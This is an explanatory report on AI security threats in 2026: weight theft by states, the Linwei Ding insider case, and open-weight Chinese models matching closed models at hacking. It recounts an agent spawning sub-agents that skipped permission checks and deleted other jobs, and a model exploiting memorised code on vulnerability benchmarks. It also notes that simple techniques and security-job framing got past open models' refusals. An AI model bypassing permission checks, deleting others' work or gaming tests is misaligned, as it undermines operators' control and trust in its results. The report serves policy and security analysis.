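The computing power a thief needs depends on how much they want to use the model. To run at a reasonable speed, the 1.4-terabyte model has to fit in the memory of the chips running it. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes each would hold it but leave little memory for processing, so a single copy would need one or two large servers. A rich criminal gang could probably buy or rent those. Searching the world's software for flaws around the clock would take many copies and a data centre, which a state is much more likely to have.

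The cost of running a stolen model would deter few thieves. In 2024, RAND estimated that using a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also avoids the cost of training the model, which is the largest expense.

A stolen model might at first work less well for the thief than for its developer. Much of a model's practical ability depends on the software around it, which lets it run programs, keep notes and recover from mistakes. GPT-5.5's only code execution in ExploitBench, for example, depended on OpenAI's own coding tool. A thief would have to steal such software too or build a substitute, which would slow a criminal more than a state with its own AI laboratories.

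A state could also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs. Unlike a laboratory that distills a model through user accounts, one with the weights could read the model's full reasoning on any subject, as often as its hardware allowed, and the developer could not cut off its access. One theft could therefore improve several later models, including some that the state might publish.

### Whether anyone would notice

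As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. RAND counts one irreversible leak, or arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. In both cases, someone with legitimate access seems to have passed on the files. Neither leak was a secret theft, and the public learned of both because anyone could download the files.

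A spy agency that stole a model would want the developer to keep trusting its defences, and could use the stolen model in ways that didn't reveal where it came from. RAND reports that most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about such a theft. After hearing nothing, they should lower the first estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks such thefts usually stay secret will hardly change their estimate.

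Whether a developer would notice depends on what it records. In one worrying incident from Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is describes it, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which led Anthropic to discover the agents. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff and all use of sensitive computers.

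That case did not involve theft, and the agent was noticed because of what it deleted. A thief can copy a file without deleting anything, so he would not have been noticed that way.

Outsiders have also noticed incidents before the developer did, as Hugging Face did in July. The August report describes contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April, probably the same case as the Discord group. They used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. The access had lasted about two weeks before Anthropic contained it.

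### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what it would cost to bring a leading AI company to SL4 or SL5. The direct costs would include separate buildings and networks, specially checked hardware, guards, and competitive salaries for security staff. Both companies are already recruiting from US intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These costs would be large for most organisations, but are probably modest next to what the companies spend on chips.

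Slower research is likely to matter more. Researchers at an AI company want to examine models, change them and run experiments at short notice. At the higher security levels, they would wait for approvals, work on isolated machines and do without many ordinary online tools. RAND argues that most work with a model doesn't require free access to its weights, which would limit the slowdown. Still, if security measures made research 10% slower, a year's work would take 13.3 months. If they made it 25% slower, it would take 16 months, and the company would have lost four months in a race where, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

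Some evidence suggests that research can continue under strong isolation. OpenAI has continued its most advanced training in the offline environment that it built to contain its agents, which also makes it harder for anyone to get data out. Anthropic is studying the problem more directly, and an October 2026 note in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype of some key workflows under extreme security practices. Still, in November the company decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, partly to secure the weights.

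SL5 is harder to combine with selling a service, because customers need to reach the model at any hour and SL5 requires almost complete isolation. A developer might settle for SL4 on the models it sells and reserve SL5 for those it uses only internally.

Money and patience may not be enough to protect model weights from states. learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's safety policy, cites RAND's conclusion that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. A government can warn a company about a specific spy operation, investigate its suppliers and test its defences using real spies' methods. The company can't do most of this alone. According to the summary, the policy now separates what Anthropic commits to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

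RAND wrote in 2024 that for adequate security, companies would have to start investing immediately and invest well beyond what then seemed likely. Two and a half years later, the two leading companies are at about SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories spend too little on security given what they say about the risks. In her view, they could do much more and the government should require it.

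There is a good economic argument for such a requirement. If a state steals a hacking model, most of the harm falls on the people the state attacks, but the developer has to pay to prevent the theft. A developer that slows down for security also loses ground to competitors that don't. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the reviews, likewise warns that better security could be very costly for the companies. A rule covering all of them would at least remove the disadvantage of going first, although it would not bind laboratories in other countries.

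Harjas goes further and argues that the United States should not let its laboratories develop stronger models until they can resist state hackers. American companies often say they must move fast to stay ahead of China. If China can steal their models, Harjas argues, the companies will lose that lead just when they would need it in order to slow down and make their models safe. This is a serious objection to racing with poor security, but a weaker case for stopping altogether, because China could also catch up on its own while American laboratories waited. The argument is strongest for a model that could do AI research by itself, since a thief could use it to build the next one.

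### Findings that developers withhold

AI companies also hold discoveries worth stealing. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that leading AI companies had made discoveries that posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, the methods that keep data on the internet secret. The companies have not disclosed them. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, issued a joint statement urging everyone to move to newer, post-quantum methods as soon as possible, according to Faisal. US officials saw no immediate or widespread danger, ynet reports.

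A finding like this could be a better target for a spy agency than the model that produced it. The explanation may fit into a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect it, and one person could memorize the main idea and leave with it. The thief would not need the chips to run a large model, though an attack on the cryptography might itself take considerable computing power. The people whose messages were decrypted would see no sign of it, because decrypting intercepted messages does not require breaking into the computers that sent them.

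Such a method would also work on traffic intercepted in the past. States collect encrypted traffic that they can't yet read and store it until they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". By a rule of thumb associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca, information is in danger when *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years it must stay secret, *y* is the number of years its owner needs to switch to stronger encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an adversary can break the old encryption. Take a diplomatic message that must stay secret for 20 years, from a ministry that needs two years to switch. The message is safe if the adversary needs 25 years to find a practical attack. If the adversary steals such an attack tomorrow, *z* falls to almost nothing, and switching protects only the messages sent afterwards.

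A stolen list of ordinary software flaws is of little use once users have installed the fixes, but fixing a flaw in an encryption algorithm can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The danger depends on which algorithms are affected and how practical the attacks are, and outsiders don't know either.

RAND names US intelligence agencies among the well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches. Outsiders obtained hacking tools that the NSA and the CIA had kept for their own use, and in 2017 criminals and states used some of the NSA's tools to attack computers around the world. Both agencies had far more experience of keeping secrets than an AI company does.

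The best protection is to tell very few people and keep the written details off ordinary company systems. But engineers and officials have to know something about a weakness before they can replace the affected systems. The US government already knows about the cryptographic discoveries, so a spy agency could also look for them within the government.

Announcing that a weakness exists, even without details, gives a state more reason to spend computing power looking for it. The NSA's warning also referred to more than one company, which suggests that another laboratory with a comparable model could find such weaknesses without stealing anything.

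## Insiders: the Linwei Ding case and the protection of know-how

Employees can often take a company's secrets without breaking into anything, because their jobs already give them access. The best-documented case in AI is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied designs for the company's AI data centres while building a business in China. A jury convicted him on fourteen counts in January 2026, and the judge overturned seven of them in August.

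### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI programs efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

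By mid-June 2022 a young Chinese company, Rongshu, had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan. He didn't tell Google about the offer or his company. In November 2023 he sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document that referred to Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

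The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines it builds from TPUs and GPUs, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They included no model weights, so nobody could have used them to attack a network. A buyer would have had to build the computers and then train a model on them, using training methods from somewhere else. The theft could have helped a competitor or a state train models more cheaply some years later.

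Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". A technical expert for the defence testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from them, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Both may be right, since Ding's start-up never built a product from the documents, but a state with experienced chip designers and plenty of money could probably have done more with them.

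The files Ding took were tiny compared with a model's weights. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, the files would total 1.4 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a 1.4-terabyte model. He uploaded them over a year, at an average of about 4 megabytes a day, roughly the size of one phone photo, so no practical limit on outgoing data would have stopped him.

### How Google's controls failed

Google had most of the protections one would expect, including guards, cameras, badges and mandatory two-factor logins. It admitted only approved devices to its network and monitored certain data transfers. It also compared badge records with the places employees logged in from, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. Ding's job gave him permission to see the files, so the controls on who could get in did not stop him.

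Google's monitoring should have caught Ding, but he copied text and diagrams into new files instead of uploading the originals. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying the material as Google's. The uploads still appeared in Google's logs, but nobody noticed them for more than a year.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and this time Google detected it. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his two Chinese companies. During the same week, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days so that Ding seemed to be at work there. According to Bloomberg Government, the employee was a former intern of Ding's.

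On about 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, Google searched his network history and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. In the three weeks since his signed statement, Ding had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. He had also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

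Google's most avoidable mistake was accepting the statement of 8 December. The company already had records that would have disproved it, and an investigator could have searched them quickly.

The defence also argued that Google hadn't protected the documents properly. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, and called the confidentiality labels incoherent. One document marked "Confidential" contained a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Prosecutors stated in the indictment that only employees who needed the trade secrets for their work could see them. The jury's verdict doesn't settle how many people had access, since the law requires only reasonable protection. But if the defence's figure is even roughly correct, Google gave far too many people access.

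### The verdict and the sentence

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The theft convictions stand, but on 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

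Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage because of the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had charged Ding over uploads that ended in spring 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. By then, Chhabria wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. In January the Justice Department had called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but the acquittal overturned that conviction.

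On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

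Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports sanctions on five entities.

A sentence like this probably won't deter many people. The restitution comes to about 13 months of the salary Rongshu offered him, and a state that wanted a particular secret could pay far more. An insider who has already left the country may never face a court.

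### Four kinds of insider

Ding seems to have acted for money and ambition. Other insiders act under threat, make mistakes, or take another job. A control that works against one kind of insider may not work against another.

| Insider | Controls that help most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steals for money or for a state | Few people with access, two-person approval, logs that someone checks | Staff wait for permission and see less of each other's work |
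| Acts under threat | Two-person approval, a confidential way to report pressure | Staff have to trust the company with private matters |
| Is careless | Clear labels, training, files that are private by default | Fewer talks and less open discussion |
| Moves to a competitor with knowledge in their head | Projects divided so that few people know the whole | Slower research and duplicated work |

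Giving fewer people access is the surest protection against insider theft. If one employee in 10,000 were willing to steal, there would be 16 such people among 160,000 employees but most likely none among 500. Vetting can also lower the proportion of potential thieves, but it works best on people who already have something to hide when they apply, and Google hired Ding three years before his first known theft.

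Two-person approval suits model weights, which few people need to copy, and Anthropic already uses it for them. It would be impractical for ordinary documents, because an engineer may open dozens in a day. It also works only if the second person is willing to refuse. Ding's former intern scanned Ding's badge for him when asked, and many people would approve a colleague's request just as readily.

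Hiring checks may not catch an employee who acts under a threat made later. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff after they join. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights makes each employee less worth threatening, because none of them can copy the weights alone. The company also needs to hear about threats early, but an employee with relatives abroad will probably keep quiet if they expect to lose their job for reporting one.

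Carelessness is the most common problem and the easiest to reduce. A system that kept files private by default would have prevented Anthropic's leak of the Mythos draft in March. Confidentiality labels help only if staff take them seriously, and staff will soon ignore them if they appear on trivial material such as a cartoon.

Employees who move to a competitor are the hardest insiders to deal with, because changing jobs is legal and often good for the field. Courts can punish those who take secrets with them. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars before becoming an Uber executive, was sentenced to 18 months after pleading guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. But a researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without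 copying a single file. No log would record that transfer of knowledge, and a court would struggle to separate the secret from the researcher's general skill.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND studied this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to its report on model weights. The sequel defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that substantially improve AI systems. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees. A spy can pick one up from a conversation or a visible screen.

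As methods improved from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. After two years, a developer therefore needed only about one-eighth as much. A country short of AI chips could in principle make up for much of the shortage by stealing two years of these improvements. In practice it would gain less, because researchers have published many of the methods and anyone can already use them.

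Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for know-how, compared with 38 for weights. The experts they consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in the company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. Even an amateur with almost no chance of stealing a well-guarded 1.4-terabyte file of weights might well overhear something useful in a café. Employees who let something slip at a party or a conference are a major risk that technical controls can't remove.

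The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for weights.

| Level | What it involves | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and good industry practice | Very little extra burden |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, a programme to detect insider threats, divided networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but possible within a normal company |
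| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Changes how the company works and may need government help |

The main principle from ISL2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few employees know the whole of anything important. A researcher might know how a training method works but not the settings the company used for its best model, so a thief or competitor who recruits that researcher gets only part of the method.

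Compartmentalisation hinders research, which depends on people combining ideas. A team that doesn't know what another team has tried will repeat its failures, and the person who could have solved a problem may never hear of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect the conflict between security and productivity at the top levels to be worse for insights than for weights, which most researchers never need to copy.

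A company can aim to protect its weights and its insights at different levels, such as the fourth level for weights and ISL2 for insights. This is sensible against criminals, who have little use for training methods, but not against a state with its own AI laboratories. Strong protection for insights is also partly wasted if the weights are easy to steal, because the weights can reveal some of the training methods.

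Ding's case shows the risk of judging a company by its list of controls. Google classified its documents and collected data to detect risky behaviour, both ISL3 controls. But the labels were apparently confusing, and the detection system missed a year of uploads.

### Counter-intelligence inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited people from US intelligence, Constantin reported in November, citing a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI's recruits include people from the CIA, and Anthropic's include people for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. That year, Anthropic set up an advisory council whose members include David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

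AI companies are also restricting access within their offices. OpenAI has closed off some areas with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. They have some reason to worry. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic said in its filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so.

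Former intelligence officers know how foreign services choose and approach their targets, which few corporate security staff do. But at a company, they can no longer search government files on an applicant's contacts, and US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. They are likely to be most useful for the kind of follow-up Google neglected in early December 2023, when nobody checked an employee's plausible explanation.

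### Objections to heavier vetting

Critics of heavier vetting worry first about discrimination. In April 2025, according to Law360, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country. He still let the charges go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. His remark doesn't prove bias, but it carries weight because he knew the case well.

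Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Suppose a company employs 500 researchers from China, one of whom would pass secrets to the Chinese state. If the company excluded all of them, it would lose 499 honest researchers, and the state could still bribe an American. Google could have caught Ding by his conduct alone, since he had two undeclared jobs and uploaded confidential files to a personal account for a year. Checks on conduct would also catch an American who did the same.

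US law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, but a company under government pressure may do so indirectly, for example by giving foreign staff less interesting work. The June export order put Anthropic under this pressure because it covered the company's foreign employees.

Strict vetting can also drive away people the company needs. Researchers who face long background checks, travel limits and suspicion from colleagues can find work elsewhere and take their knowledge with them. If some of them return to China, vetting will have caused the transfer of know-how it was meant to prevent. This loss is easier to justify for the small group that can copy weights than for a whole research department.

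The effect on whistleblowers may be the most serious safety objection. An employee who wants to show a regulator that a company has hidden a dangerous incident may need to copy internal records, which looks just like theft in the logs. Ding claimed to have been collecting evidence of his work. US law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but that does little to reassure an employee who expects the internal-risk team to catch them before they can make the report.

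A company could reduce this fear by letting staff take concerns to an outside body with the right to inspect the company's records, so that staff wouldn't have to copy anything. It could also have someone outside the management chain review investigations of employees. Both measures would give more people access to sensitive information, though a few vetted inspectors would pose much less risk than the 160,000 people who could reportedly open Google's documents.

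## Open release: from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

An attacker can download a model whose developer publishes the weights, without bribing an employee or breaking into a laboratory. Between June and November 2026, the Chinese companies Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot released four open-weight models that came steadily closer to the best closed models at hacking. The first, GLM-5.2, was about as good as American models from the previous winter. The last, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests of attacks on simulated company networks.

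### GLM-5.2 and the lag in July 2026

AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that scores about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, does this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest tasks are suited to someone with technical training but little security knowledge, and the eight hardest require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 scored about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

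The open models did worse on "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did not get as far as the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. It gives less weight to the seven-month figure because it has few cyber ranges, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may lose track of a long task.

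The American estimate was similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as close to Opus 4.6's, which implies a lag of four months. But GLM-5.2 was much weaker than the best closed models at building exploits. It reached 21.4% of ExploitBench's milestones across all 41 flaws, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8.

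Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 more highly than CAISI did. In their tests, it matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results are consistent with CAISI's, because finding a flaw often takes less skill than turning it into a working attack.

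The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full run of "The Last Ones" cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, though repeated attempts only help if the model sometimes succeeds.

### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users of its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the joint AISI and CAISI assessment of 23 July, Kimi K3 reached 32% of ExploitBench's milestones, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and got to step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

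The leading American models were still far ahead. On average, they reached step 28.5 and achieved code execution on 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, so the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. The best closed model completed it seven times in ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try many weakly defended networks, but a company that monitors its network would probably detect the attacker during the failed attempts.

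### GLM-5.3 and the jump in exploit building

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. The company built it on the same base model and wrote that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). In post-training, a developer takes a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text and trains it further on particular skills. This takes much less time than training a new base model, which helps explain how the model improved so quickly.

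Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). If Zhipu counted milestones the same way CAISI does, that score was three points below Mythos Preview's. GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, another test of work with vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic confirmed the main point six weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Chance could easily account for the difference.

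*Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written French news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. An average ExploitBench run with Mythos Preview cost ten times as much in May, but the tasks were different.

Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it competes with Zhipu, which charges less, and would benefit from rules against open release. It had also accused Zhipu of copying Claude earlier that month. But Zhipu, which has the opposite interest, had already published similar results, and government testers broadly agreed. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues note. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超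 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic's bias is therefore more likely to affect its conclusions than its measurements.

The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Like the earlier open models, GLM-5.3 seems to have been closer to the best closed models on some skills than on others, but this time the stronger skill was exploit building.

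Irregular also found a problem with tests of how well models find flaws. It inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A model can spot an inserted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it remembers. This wouldn't help it find a real unknown flaw, because the remembered version would contain the same flaw. Closed models also do this, so the problem casts doubt on the scores of both open and closed models.

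### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges harder than "The Last Ones".

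In the tests described in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), both models used the same agent software and standard hacking tools, without internet access. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi as Moonshot offered it. In the first range, Doing Life, the attacker starts inside a small company network and has to complete 23 steps. Every machine runs antivirus software, network traffic carries cryptographic signatures, and weaker login methods don't work. In Doing Life Advanced, the attacker starts outside the network with only a vulnerable website to attack, and the machines inside are fully patched.

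Kimi completed Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 completed it in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average. Kimi also completed the advanced version once, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Neither model solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in 12 attempts, though GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every run they completed.

These samples are small, so three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and two in ten with one between about 3% and 56%. AISI's "comparably" is therefore about the strongest claim the data support, and the results don't establish that Kimi is the better attacker.

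According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker also pays for failed attempts. If those cost the same, taking over a network would cost an average of $140 for Doing Life and $420 for the advanced version. Failed runs may cost more, since they can continue until the model uses up its budget of 200 million tokens, but the price would still deter almost no one.

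Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were due about two weeks later, so the lag was still within the 4 to 7 months that AISI had estimated in July. AISI based that estimate on models that predated the big jump in closed models' abilities. In these tests, open models repeated the jump on the same schedule, which AISI had warned might not happen.

A lag in months can be converted into a rough difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If so, when open models lag by *L* months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/4.7) times as long, which is 1.8 times for a four-month lag and 2.8 times for seven. Open models stay behind by about the same factor, but the tasks they can handle keep getting longer.

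If the lag holds, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy should arrive between about April and July 2027, counting from AISI's report of 1 December on the OpenAI models. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. That date could change if the next strong closed models are released late or a Chinese laboratory catches up faster than before.

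### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

The four releases may not form a single upward trend. The table gives the main results that include a closed model for comparison.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Its result | Closed model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Share of ExploitBench milestones | 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench flaws with code execution, out of 41 | 0 | Leading American models: 20 on average |
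| Kimi K3 | Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | Leading American models: 28.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Successful exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Completed attacks on Doing Life, out of 10 | 3 | Mythos 5: 2 |

The rows measure different things. A model can reach many of ExploitBench's early milestones without ever finishing an exploit, as Kimi K3 did when it scored 32% without achieving code execution. Scores also depend on whether they reflect the best of several runs or an average over all attempts. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 44% of ExploitBench's flaws when Lee and Brumley counted the best of three runs, but succeeded in under 14% of attempts in Anthropic's comparison. The main reason is probably that Anthropic counted every attempt, though the tasks may also have differed.

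Even when the goal is the same, such as code execution, scores can differ widely between tests. In Moonshot's own test, a model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recent flaw and three attempts to achieve code execution. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of these tasks but achieved code execution on none of the ExploitBench flaws. A browser engine may be a harder target, or Moonshot's hints may help a lot.

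Testers also work under different conditions. Some run a model on their own machines and others use the developer's service, and they differ in the software they put around the model and the limits on how much text it can process. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% in one assessment and 24% in the next, so a difference of two or three points between testers means little.

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, but some results are missing. AISI did not test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro builds exploits, and there are no published results for GLM-5.3 on Doing Life. So it isn't possible to say which of the two is more useful to an attacker, who could download both.

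### Why nobody can undo a release

The developer of a closed model can withdraw or restrict it after release. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it later brought Fable back with an extra filter. Neither step would have been possible with published weights, because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep them and pass them on. Even if the developer deletes its own copy, the model can spread again from any copy that survives.

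Publishing a model's weights removes the same controls as a theft would, because the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans don't apply to a copy on someone else's server. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model could add its own filters, but an attacker can choose a different company or run the model privately.

The developer trains refusals into the model, so they come with the weights, but AISI writes that this training is often easy to reverse. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals without trying to remove them, so it treats the results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. Unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 were circulating by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA.

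Attackers have rarely needed to go to that trouble. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, and Irregular reported no refusals at all. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks either. The models seem more likely to refuse an openly criminal request than dangerous work that looks like an ordinary security job, so a sensible attacker would present the work as one.

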